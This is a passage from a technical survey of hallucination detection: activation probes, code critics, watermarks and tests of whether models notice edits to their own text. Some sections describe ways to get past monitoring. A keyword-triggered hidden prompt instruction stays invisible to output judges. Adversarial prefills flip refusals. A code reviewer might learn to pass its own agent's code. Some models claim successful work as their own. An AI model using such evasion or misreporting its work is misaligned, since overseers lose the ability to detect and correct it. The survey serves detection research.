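The choice of training labels also made a large difference. The team trained other probes on up to 428,619 quiz answers, which were labelled by how well they matched the correct answer and shown to the observer without a source. On *RAGTruth*, these probes scored only 0.642 to 0.723. They also differed in other ways, such as using all the entries, but they still scored 0.080 to 0.208 below full-width probes trained on the *RAGTruth* labels.

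### Reading the observer and asking it

On the 2,700 *RAGTruth* test responses, the Grounding Probe had an AUROC of 0.879 with the smallest observer, 0.884 with Qwen2.5 7B, 0.888 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.894 with the largest. The largest observer has almost five times as many parameters as the smallest, but using it raised the AUROC by only 0.015 and increased the average time per response from 60 to 198 ms.

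Rathmayr and colleagues then prompted the same four observers directly, asking whether any part of the answer was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The AUROCs ranged from 0.418 for Llama to 0.728 for the largest Qwen model. For every observer, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.166 higher.

This suggests that the hidden states contain information that doesn't appear in the verdict, but the comparison is uneven. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one prompt and didn't adapt it to each model, so a better prompt might score much higher. Llama scored below chance, so reversing its answers would have improved its score, which looks more like a problem with the prompt than a lack of information. The probe also learned from 15,090 labelled answers, while the prompt gave the observers no examples. A fairer comparison would be with a model of similar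 size trained on the same labels. The 4-billion-parameter verifier that Dong and colleagues fine-tuned on *RAGTruth* had an F1 of 0.847 for whole responses, well above the best probe's 0.763.

A probe is more useful as a partner for a token classifier. Rathmayr and colleagues took the highest token score from LettuceDetect-large, s₁, and the probe's probability, s₂, and averaged them with slightly unequal weights:

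s = 0.45 s₁ + 0.55 s₂

With the largest observer, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect-large alone and 0.894 for the probe alone. With the smallest observer, it reached 0.915. F1 rose from LettuceDetect's 0.792 to 0.820, but the team chose the weights using the test set. Equal weights gave an F1 of 0.804, so more than half of the gain depends on that choice. The AUROC was practically the same with either set of weights.

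Combining the two verifiers probably helps because they are good at different tasks. LettuceDetect was slightly better on business descriptions (0.897 against 0.880), and the probe was much better on news summaries (0.838 against 0.746), perhaps because the observer is many times larger.

Sending only LettuceDetect's uncertain cases to the probe should save time, and it improved the ranking. But it lowered F1 by 0.026 to 0.042, even with the best possible threshold, because the two models' scores are on different scales and no single threshold suits both.

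### Choosing the features by hand

The Grounding Probe learns during training which activations matter. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) instead designed eighteen features that they expected to differ between faithful and invented answers. They call the observer a "proxy analyzer".

The most important feature is how strongly the answer's tokens draw on the source. The system measures this for every attention head, a component that determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. A second feature measures whether that attention is spread out or concentrated on a few tokens. Together, these two features account for over 88% of the total feature importance in a random forest, one of the system's classifiers. Other features track the size of the activations from layer to layer, how early the observer's next-word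 predictions stabilize, and which answer token draws least on the source. Because many features have a separate value for each layer or head, the system computes between 491 and 2,135 numbers per answer, depending on the observer.

Two of the eighteen features compare the texts by length and by shared words, and another is the score from HHEM-2.1, Vectara's text classifier, so the system doesn't rely on activations alone.

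Singh and colleagues collected 72,135 examples from five datasets: HaluEval, RAGTruth, MedHallu, MiniCheck's synthetic data and ANLI. They used 70% for training and combined four standard classifiers into one. A version trained only on RAGTruth did better on that dataset. They tested seven observers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the best AUROC for each was between 0.814 and 0.837.

Those scores are lower than the Grounding Probe's, but the test sets differ. Singh and colleagues split up the 15,090 responses that others use for training, and apparently did not use the standard 2,700 test responses. They also cut every source to 1,200 characters, or roughly 200 words. An answer supported only by later text would therefore look invented to the observer.

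They also highlight that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters beat one with 8 billion, scoring 0.822 against 0.819. Rathmayr and colleagues' margins of error were about ±0.013 on a slightly larger test set, so the difference is probably due to chance. The more reliable finding is that model size mattered little, which agrees with the Grounding Probe's results.

Singh and colleagues kept LLM-AggreFact out of training. On that collection, the seven versions had balanced accuracies of 67.1% to 69.9%, compared with 75.0% for MiniCheck. They attribute these results to the shortened sources, since the collection's documents average about 3,000 characters. With longer documents, six to nine of the features, depending on the observer, reversed direction, so values that had indicated an error now indicated a faithful answer. Word overlap reversed because a short answer shares a smaller part of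 its vocabulary with a longer document, however faithful the answer is.

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) used an even smaller observer, Qwen3-0.6B, and two kinds of feature adapted from ReDeEP. One measures how similar each sentence of the answer is to the part of the source that an attention head focuses on. The other measures how much each layer's stored knowledge changes the next-word prediction. On GPT-4.1-mini's answers to questions about company reports, a classifier using these features had an F1 of 75.4, while the same small model scored 44.8 when asked directly to judge the answers. The classifier caught 94% of the faulty answers, but 37% of the answers it flagged were not faulty. LettuceDetect produced the labels and other language models confirmed them, so the test partly measures how well the classifier agrees with another verifier.

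### Flagging names and dates as they appear

All these observers need a source to compare the answer with. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that check facts about the world without a source. They normally attach the probe to the generator, so it can score each token as the model writes. The probe looks for invented entities, such as people, places, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries and a single token can complete one.

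To get training data, the researchers asked several open models for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and famous people. Anthropic's commercial model Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in the answers and looked each one up on the web. It labelled an entity as hallucinated if the search contradicted it or found too little information. A human agreed with 84% of the 50 labels they checked. In a test with planted errors, the procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The probes are therefore trained on quite noisy labels, and the same kind of noise affects their test scores.

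The training method has to cope with labels that cover more text than the actual mistake. If the phrase "born in 2002" has the wrong year, only the last digits may be at fault, but all its tokens get the label "hallucinated". The loss therefore has two parts:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, maxᵢ∈ₛ pᵢ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the error measure LettuceDetect also uses. The first sum covers every token i, with label yᵢ and predicted probability pᵢ, and gives entity tokens ten times the weight of others. The second sum covers every entity s and counts only its highest-scoring token. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe starts by learning from every token and later needs only one high score within a false entity, while all the tokens in a correct entity must score low.

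Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version that adds small adjustable parts, called LoRA adapters, to the layers below the probe. The adapters change the activations to make errors easier to detect, but they can also change what the generator writes. A penalty on changes to the generator's word probabilities kept this side effect small.

On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.867 for individual entities, and the version with adapters had 0.905. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.714. The probes were not trained on maths problems, which contain few entities, but scored 0.864 and 0.875 on them. They may therefore detect something broader than invented names, perhaps the model's confidence in its answer.

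The error rates are still high for practical use. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, the better probe catches 72% of the false ones. In an answer with 50 correct names and dates, that means about five false alarms. Obeso and colleagues also had the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score was too high. Reducing wrong answers substantially this way also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

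The design can also miss false claims about how real entities are related. For example, if an engineer named Ada Holm repaired the Tarn Bridge but did not open it, the sentence "Ada Holm opened the Tarn Bridge in 1974" is false even though the engineer, bridge and year are all real. Labels sometimes cover a longer phrase in such cases, but the probe mainly targets made-up entities.

These probes can also work on text that another model wrote, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The model with the probe then has to process the finished text in an extra pass.

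### Why scores on *RAGTruth* disagree

Other tests on *RAGTruth* have given much worse results for activations. On only about 500 responses in total, SAPLMA probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.46. Nearly all of about twenty other detection methods scored between 0.39 and 0.57, close to guessing, but one measure of how much activations vary reached 0.78.

SAPLMA did better in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which had four newer open models write new answers to *RAGTruth* prompts and used GPT-4o-mini to label them. SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on the generator, while seven other methods that use activations ranged from 0.51 to 0.84. Activations can therefore look useless or fairly informative on the same dataset.

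Part of the difference may come from scoring different tasks together. Business descriptions contain errors far more often than the other two kinds of response, so a detector can do well just by recognising them. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. On Llama-2-7B's responses, it had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with published scores of 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.733 for ReDeEP. When they scored each task separately, SAPLMA fell to between 0.55 and 0.60, and an ordinary linear probe fell from 0.795 to between 0.64 and 0.69.

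The Grounding Probe also benefits from the mixture, but much less. With the largest observer, it averaged 0.859 across the three tasks separately, compared with 0.894 for all responses together. Answer length doesn't explain its score either. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664, but the probe still reached 0.881 when Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length.

No experiment has isolated why the small test came out so badly, but an obvious possible cause is the number of examples. A hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries, so a probe can easily memorise 400 training answers. The Grounding Probe memorised even its 15,090 training answers until Rathmayr and colleagues restricted it. But SAPLMA reached 0.91 on HaluBench with equally few examples as the small test. Perhaps a small sample is enough when the errors are easy to separate, as planted errors often are,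 but not for the natural errors in *RAGTruth*.

The reading position may also matter. SAPLMA read a single token in the small test, while Li and colleagues averaged over the answer. In Rathmayr and colleagues' comparison, reading a single token near the end of the answer was clearly worse than averaging, though still better than chance, and reading at the end of the prompt was no better than chance. If the activations in the small test came from before the answer began, that alone would explain the result.

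Numeric precision is a less likely cause. The small test stored the model's weights compressed to 4 bits, while the Grounding Probe used 16 bits. Compression may remove some information, but the known large losses come from training a probe at one precision and using it at another, and the small test apparently used 4 bits throughout.

With many labelled answers and averaging over the whole response, the Grounding Probe finds a clear signal within each task, so the near-chance scores don't show that activations lack the information. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't train a probe on a generator's activations under the same conditions, so it is still unknown whether an observer's activations are as good as the generator's own.

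### What the probe depends on instead

An observer probe does not need the generator's weights, but it works only with the observer, layer, input template and numeric precision used in its training. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally found that training and running the probe at different precisions lowered its AUROC by between 0.02 and 0.16. A loss of 0.16 would take the best probe from 0.894 to about 0.73, well below both versions of LettuceDetect. This is a practical risk because operators often compress models to save memory, and the probe would still return plausible probabilities without any warning.

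Rathmayr and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained on one observer works on another, but they expect each observer to need its own, for the same reason that a probe trained on one generator doesn't fit the next. The labelled answers can be reused for the new probe, but the activations have to be extracted again, which takes less than an hour per model on a data-centre graphics processor. An unfamiliar type of model also needs a new search for the best layer.

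Depending on an open observer is easier to manage than depending on a commercial generator. The generator's provider can replace it at any time, but an operator can keep a copy of the observer unchanged for years. This ensures that the probe can still run, but its accuracy may fall if a new generator makes errors that the training answers didn't contain.

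## Detecting text that was altered on purpose

An answer can also be wrong because somebody changed it. The change can happen at several points between the user's question and the text the user finally reads. In the case of the Tarn Bridge, it could take any of these forms:

- Editing after generation. The generator writes that the bridge opened in 1931, and a person or program changes the year to 1937 before anyone reads it.
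- Swapping words during generation. A program replaces a word as soon as the generator has written it, and the generator continues from the altered text.
- Changing the reasoning. Someone deletes or rewrites a step in a model's written reasoning, and the model answers from the altered notes.
- Prefilling. Someone writes the opening of a reply, or a whole earlier reply, and presents it to the model as its own words.
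- Changing the system. Someone substitutes a cheaper model or adds an instruction to the hidden prompt, without touching the finished text.
- Corrupting a document during editing. A user asks a model to sort a list of bridges by county, and some of the opening dates change along the way. This is usually an accident, so it isn't strictly tampering, but the user still has to find changes that nobody asked for.

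A verifier with access to the source can flag 1937 as unsupported, but it can't determine whether the language model generated it or someone inserted it later. Very few researchers have trained a model to recognise tampering itself.

### A code critic trained on planted bugs

The best-documented model trained on tampered outputs checks computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a GPT-4-type model that OpenAI trained to review Python code written by ChatGPT. People planted the errors by hand, whereas most training sets for verifiers rely on automatic injection. The procedure had five steps:

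1. A contractor edits one or more subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describes each one as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
3. The same contractor ranks three model-written reviews together with their own description of the bug.
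4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write reviews that the reward model scores highly.
5. When the critic is in use, a search program produces 28 candidate reviews and picks one.

The search program picks the review with the highest value of

score = r + λk

where r is the reward model's score, k is the number of passages the review criticises, and λ sets how much length counts. A larger λ gives longer reviews, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms.

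OpenAI says it has the same person plant the bug and rate the reviews because that person can easily tell which review caught it. Without a known bug, raters have to judge whether an obscure complaint is correct and whether the review missed something.

In code with planted bugs, CriticGPT caught substantially more bugs than human reviewers did, and raters preferred model-written reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers were contractors OpenAI used for training ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review.

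On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews in 63% of cases. A human had already noticed each of these bugs, so the result doesn't show how well CriticGPT does on natural bugs that people overlook. In one example, a function was supposed to open only files in a certain directory. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with the directory's name, and CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass.

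Training critics on planted bugs helped them with natural ones. When McAleese and colleagues left the altered code out of the training data, the critics did much worse on both kinds, although GPT-4 rather than people scored that comparison. The researchers suspect that raters disagreed more about reviews of unaltered code, which gave the reward model poorer data.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and flagged trivial issues, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than human reviewers. People who worked from its draft reviews wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, with fewer false alarms than CriticGPT produced alone.

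McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read its review substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. In a separate check without the critic, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the critic did, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and the raters had read its objections.

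CriticGPT looks for bugs, not signs of tampering, so it would find nothing if someone rewrote a function without breaking it. Its developers also trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with code, using equal numbers of altered and unaltered examples. Small models performed poorly, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size. The developers only wanted to make sure that the planted bugs weren't too obvious, but this is one of the few tests of a model trained to recognise tampering. A classifier could still have succeeded by finding the bug itself rather than a trace of the editing.

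### From the critic to a code reviewer

Eighteen months later, OpenAI researchers concluded that CriticGPT hadn't been suitable for practical use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which can read the whole code repository and run programs. Both abilities helped it find more serious bugs with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review helped further.

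They also accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. If P is the chance that a reported bug is real, the expected value of reporting it is

P × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose missing a real bug loses 60 minutes, checking a report takes 10, and a false alarm loses another 10 through broken concentration. The report is then worth making if P, the probability that the bug is real, is above 20/70, or about 29%. A complaint about a typo in a comment saves so little time that it may not be worth making even if it's correct.

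By October 2025 the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on human-written changes.

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to catch bugs that an AI system introduces "accidentally or intentionally", but their results come from ordinary code, so they don't show how many deliberately hidden bugs the reviewer would catch. The reviewer and the coding agent also use the same underlying model, which might learn to write code that passes its own checks. The team compares how often comments on Codex's code and on human code lead to changes, and has seen no clear sign that this is happening. With less computation, however, the reviewer found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code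 than in human code.

Programs with ready-made tests are scarce, so running code to check it isn't always possible. *Aletheia* (2026) therefore studies verifiers that can be used instead.

### Models rarely report changes to their own text

A separate checker would matter less if generators could detect interference themselves. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open models by changing their answers during generation. Every time a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. Each model answered 100 simple factual questions with each of 101 replacements, for 10,100 trials per model. Three other language models then judged by majority vote how the model had reacted in each reply.

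Cetoli also measured surprisal, which shows how unexpected a token is to the model:

s = −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token. Cetoli averaged this over the eight tokens after each swap and subtracted the average from an undisturbed answer to the same question. It rose in all 19 models, but that had little to do with what the replies mentioned:

| Model | Replies that remark on the odd word | Replies that mention a swap | Rise in surprisal |
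|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 1.3% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 0.0% | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 0.0% | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3% | 0.0% | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1% | 0.0% | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1% | 0.0% | 0.06 |

A rise of 0.54 means the typical probability of the next tokens fell by about 42%, and a rise of 0.06 means it fell by about 6%.

Across all models, fewer than one reply in a thousand said that someone had swapped a word. Most replies became incoherent, repeated themselves or got stuck on the swapped word. Those that commented on it usually gave an innocent explanation. One apologised for writing "Rowboat" by mistake, and another said the user must have mistyped the question.

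Cetoli reports that surprisal rises on average over thousands of trials, but not whether it can distinguish one altered reply from one clean reply. Some of the rise may come from the breakdown that followed the swap, since incoherent text is harder to predict anyway. A checker in ordinary use also wouldn't have an undisturbed answer for comparison. The swaps are also so obvious that any verifier that reads the finished text could find them, such as "scarf" in the middle of a sentence about the capital of Australia. Someone who wanted to deceive readers would choose a plausible word.

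In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked four large open models whether their reasoning had been altered, a question the models discussed above were not asked. The researchers altered half of the reasoning texts and warned the models that this might have happened. The models did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and often not by a statistically significant margin, even when the researchers had cut off the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. Without the warning, accuracy was at chance.

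Finding the altered step was harder still. When a model was told that one step was missing or reworded, it located that step in only a few percent of cases. Accuracy was much higher, between 42.5% and 89.5%, when the researchers had inserted an irrelevant step, presumably because such a step looks out of place. In a related test, where the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the previous one, detection fell well below chance.

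The models detected changes to their own reasoning about as well as changes to other models' reasoning. Napa and colleagues take this to mean that the models use a general ability to spot odd reasoning, not special knowledge of how they write. If so, a separate checker is at no disadvantage because it didn't write the text. They also suggest that further training might improve detection, but they didn't try it.

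Commercial models have done better with prefilled text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they prefer independent or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven rephrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice and asked the model whether any of its earlier words came from someone else. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text was inserted, and never attributed its own text to someone else. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

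Opus 4.5 also often returned to its original preference without reporting an insertion, and it sometimes identified an insertion but followed it anyway. To catch both kinds of case, an operator would have to watch for explicit reports as well as returns to the original preference.

Some apparent detection depended on accidental clues. Testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Opus 4.5 cited these as evidence that the text wasn't its own. When Wang and colleagues removed the tags, the results changed substantially. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim coding work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost all the coding work it saw, including most of its own successful work. Detection rates are therefore of little use unless the test also includes text the model wrote.

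In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tried to train models to report tampering with their replies. They studied ten open models in cases where a prefilled opening changed whether the model refused a request. When asked afterwards whether they had meant the reply, the models said they had 25.3% of the time on average. Fine-tuning could make answers to that question more accurate, but the improvement didn't carry over when the models were asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply. On most models, fine-tuning also made the prefilling more effective.

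### Judges that read only the output

A general language model prompted as a judge is the obvious substitute when no trained checker exists. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, tested this on systems that someone had altered. They changed one component at a time: the model, the hidden prompt, the tools, the documents it retrieves, the supporting software, or a program that edits the finished text. Three scorers then judged 7,560 outputs from clean and altered systems:

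| Scorer | Clean outputs accepted | Altered systems' outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% |

Many of the accepted outputs were correct, so a judge asked about quality was right to pass them. The title's claim about stronger judges is also less certain than it sounds. It rests on only three scorers, and the two language models also accepted more of the clean outputs than the rules did. Rather than declining steadily, the gap between clean and altered systems rose from 9.0 points for the rules to 10.6 for Qwen3-8B, then fell to 5.6 for GPT-5-nano.

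In a second, more convincing test, Su and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to flag outputs that seemed to come from an altered system. It flagged 54.0% of the clean outputs, 52.6% of those from systems with an altered prompt, and 51.2% of those from systems with altered supporting software. An operator who relied on it would reject more than half of the clean outputs and still be unable to tell which outputs came from altered systems.

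Editing the finished text was the easiest kind of tampering to detect, but GPT-5-nano still accepted 77.4% of the edited outputs, and the fixed rules accepted 61.9%. The rules caught every edited output in two of the five kinds of task, including the one that tested for leaked secrets, but missed some in the other three. Output checks work when a test happens to cover the altered behaviour.

A tamperer can exploit this. In another experiment, the researchers added a harmful instruction to the hidden prompt, and the instruction took effect only when the user's request contained a certain word. The altered system made exactly the same decisions as the clean one on the ordinary test tasks, but 81% of its outputs were harmful when the request contained that word.

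The limit can be stated exactly. Let ε be the average difference between the output distributions of the clean and altered systems, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. For any test that reads N outputs,

|P(alarm | altered) − P(alarm | clean)| ≤ Nε

If tampering affects one output in a thousand, a test on 100 outputs can flag the altered system at most 10 percentage points more often than the clean one. If tampering affects none of the outputs on the test questions, no judge can detect it, however many outputs it checks.

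Su and colleagues avoid this limit by checking the system directly. They compute a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, for each component and compare it with the declared value. This caught every change to a declared component but missed changes to undeclared ones, such as a template that formats the user's messages. It also flagged a harmless rewording of the prompt. The check needs access to the running system, which customers of commercial providers normally don't have.

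### Why the text alone isn't enough

A clumsy change may leave a trace, such as an odd word or a sentence in a different style. A fluent, plausible change leaves none, because the generator could have written the same text itself. Bayes' rule shows what follows:

odds of tampering given the text = prior odds × P(text | tampering) / P(text | no tampering)

Suppose someone tampers with one answer in a thousand and always changes the bridge's opening year to 1937. Suppose the generator also makes this mistake on its own in 2% of its answers. The fraction on the right is then 1/0.02, or 50, and the odds of tampering are about 1 to 20. Even if a verifier establishes with certainty that 1937 is wrong, the chance that someone tampered with the answer is only about 5%.

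If the generator would have written 1937 only once in 100,000 answers, the same calculation gives odds of about 100 to 1 in favor of tampering. The generator's probabilities can therefore be strong evidence. But a checker needs the same model and prompt to calculate them, and a tamperer who imitates the generator's usual mistakes can keep the odds low.

There are four main kinds of extra evidence, and each leaves a gap:

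| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The source | 1937 is unsupported | Who introduced the error, and whether anyone deleted a sentence |
| The original answer | Every change | Whether someone also altered the stored copy |
| The generator's probabilities | The generator was unlikely to write 1937 | Whether this was one of its own rare mistakes |
| A secret key | The text no longer fits a pattern or signature made with the key | Whether the change did any harm |

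Only the first row describes what most trained verifiers do. They are trained to judge whether a text matches its source, not whether someone altered it, even though the errors injected into their training data are deliberate changes to correct answers.

Few researchers have trained and tested a separate model to detect text that was altered on purpose. The small classifiers built alongside CriticGPT come closest. The text-only classifier in *SVIP* was built to detect substituted models rather than edited sentences, and it made many mistakes. CriticGPT itself was trained to find bugs, while Nguyen and colleagues trained generators to report on themselves. These studies therefore give little basis for estimating how well a trained verifier would recognise tampering in ordinary prose.

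### Watermarks that show where someone edited

A provider can use a secret key to put a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, into text as the generator writes it. The key then makes it possible to check the text without the original. Most watermarks are meant to survive editing so that they can show which model wrote a text. *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (Xie, Siddeek and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark designed to be disrupted by edits.

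In the simplest version, the key divides the vocabulary into two sets, A and B. The generator favours A for the first token, B for the second, A for the third, and so on. If p(u) is the normal probability of token u, the new probability is

p′(u) = p(u) × e^(δ·m(u)) / Z

where m(u) is 1 if u belongs to the favoured set and 0 otherwise, δ is the strength of the watermark, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

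A checker with the key then looks at each pair of neighbouring tokens, which should come from different sets. Suppose the text follows the pattern A B A B A B and someone replaces the fourth token with one from A. The sequence becomes A B A A A B. Both pairs that contain the fourth token are now A A, so the checker flags that position.

If an edit replaces a token from set B with another token from B, the alternating pattern stays intact and the checker doesn't detect the change. Deleting two neighbouring tokens also preserves the alternation. Xie and colleagues therefore tried a longer pattern with four sets, A C A D B C B D, which detects such deletions much better.

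The test used 64-token passages, with the threshold set so that false alarms affected 10% of the positions far from any edit. A flag counted as correct if it fell within three tokens of the edit. Since one false flag covers at least seven positions, this setting allows up to about one false alarm per passage on average. Accuracy was high for longer edits, but the method was weak on edits of one or two tokens, which can be enough to change 1931 to 1937.

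Several of the same researchers later designed *Anchor-ECC* (Deng, Siddeek and colleagues, 2026), which uses an error-correcting code, a method for detecting damaged data. Tokens from one half of the vocabulary count as 0 and those from the other half as 1. The generator writes blocks of seven tokens, each followed by a boundary word from a special list of 150. Only ten of the 128 possible patterns of zeros and ones are valid. Two rules define them, one suited to insertions and deletions and the other to substitutions.

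The rule for insertions and deletions multiplies each digit by its position and adds the results. The total must leave a fixed remainder when divided by 8. If that remainder is 6, there are ten valid blocks. One is 1110000, because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If someone replaces the third token with one that counts as 0, the total drops to 3 and the block is no longer valid.

How well this works depends on how strongly the generator has to follow the pattern. The ranges below cover three models, and the last column gives perplexity for Qwen3-8B, where a higher number means less natural text:

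| Strength (δ) | Edited blocks flagged | Untouched blocks flagged | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18–26% | 1.2–8.5% | 23 |
| 5 | 34–54% | 1.6–21.2% | 32 |
| 20 | 99.7–99.8% | 0.3–7.5% | 67 |

Without a watermark, the perplexity was about 2. At a strength of 20, the favoured tokens become about 485 million times more likely relative to the others, so the generator almost never departs from the pattern. This makes the text worse, and one answer at this setting attributed the small frames of marathon runners to "competitive modesty". A larger list of boundary words roughly halved Qwen3-8B's perplexity, but may make detection less reliable.

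The near-perfect detection rate also depends on the test edits, since every substitution changed a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. In a more realistic test, a language model rewrote parts of the answers, and some of its replacements stayed within the same half of the vocabulary. The strongest setting then flagged 91.9% of the edited blocks and 9.2% of the untouched ones. It caught harmless edits, such as grammar corrections, about as often as malicious ones, such as distorted claims (93.4% and 90.4% of blocks), so a person still has to read a flagged passage to tell which kind of edit it contains.

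Deng and colleagues also tested the earlier four-set pattern on Qwen3-8B. At a strength of 20, this pattern flagged 82.9% of edited blocks and 13.8% of untouched ones, while the new design flagged 99.7% and 7.5%. At a strength of 2, the earlier pattern was useless because it flagged every untouched block.

Cocktail, the system in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of the loss in quality by adjusting the generator's probabilities so that, averaged over all possible keys, each token stays as likely as it was without a watermark. It detects whether someone edited a text, but not where. It puts two signals into every token. For each signal, the key marks about half the vocabulary as "green" at each step, and the generator slightly favours green tokens. The robust signal's green tokens depend only on the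 previous token, so an edit disturbs the signal only briefly. The fragile signal's green tokens depend on all the preceding text, so one edit scrambles the signal for the rest of the answer.

A checker counts how many tokens are green. If G out of n checks are green, the score is

z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

With 240 green results out of 400, z is 4. Chance alone would produce a score that high about three times in 100,000. If both scores are high, the text is intact. If only the robust score is high, someone has edited it. If the robust score is low, the text has no recognisable watermark.

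Cocktail flagged between 89.5% and 100% of altered texts while wrongly flagging 1% of intact ones. Four ordinary watermarks caught at most 23.1%, and the perplexity of Cocktail's text was about the same as theirs. But the test edits were large, replacing 5% or 10% of the tokens or changing enough words to reverse the sentiment of the text. In a 300-token text, 5% is 15 tokens, far more than one changed year. Feng and colleagues also note that an edit near the end disturbs only the last part of the fragile signal, so the checker may miss it.

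An exact digital signature should catch even the smallest edit, but hiding one inside the text can cause a checker to reject text that nobody has edited. Feng and colleagues tested Bileve, an earlier system that signs the numerical codes of the tokens, and found that it rejected 91.1% of unmodified texts. This happened because some codes can change when a checker converts the delivered text back into tokens, even though the words stay the same.

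### Comparing a document with the original

A checker who has a safe copy of the original doesn't need a verifier model or a watermark. Comparing the two texts character by character finds every edit, including a single changed digit, without training or false alarms. Watermarks are mainly useful when the checker has the watermark's key but no copy of the original, for example when an answer has passed through several websites.

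Comparing a document with its original is difficult when the document is supposed to change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) studied this with pairs of instructions, the second of which reverses the first. For example, a model might split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. The researchers chained ten such pairs, or 20 edits, for documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and computer code.

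The three best of the 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had lost only 3% to 6% of the content after two edits, but an average of about 25% by the end. The losses came from occasional severe errors rather than gradual decline, and a user who checked only the first few results could easily have missed them. Newer models may do better, but short tests don't reliably predict how a model will perform over many edits. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20, GPT 5 had fallen to 48% and Kimi K2.5 to 64%.

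The researchers wrote a separate comparison program for each field to measure the damage. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and weights them at 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, while writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams has no effect. General measures of text similarity and a GPT 5.4 judge explained at most 25% of the variation in these scores (a correlation of about 0.5). Here too, an untrained judge did poorly, even though it was given the original.

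The programs work because each pair of edits should restore the original. In ordinary use, a comparison also finds the changes the user asked for, and somebody has to separate them from the rest. The user can still check anything that shouldn't have changed. For example, sorting a list of bridges by county shouldn't change any opening dates, so a short program can match each bridge by name and report every date that differs.

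## How detection accuracy is measured and inflated

Nearly every accuracy figure for a verifier comes from testing it on labelled answers. A verifier can do well on such a test without checking anything. Even if it does find errors, most of the alarms it raises in use can still be false.

### When the test gives the answer away

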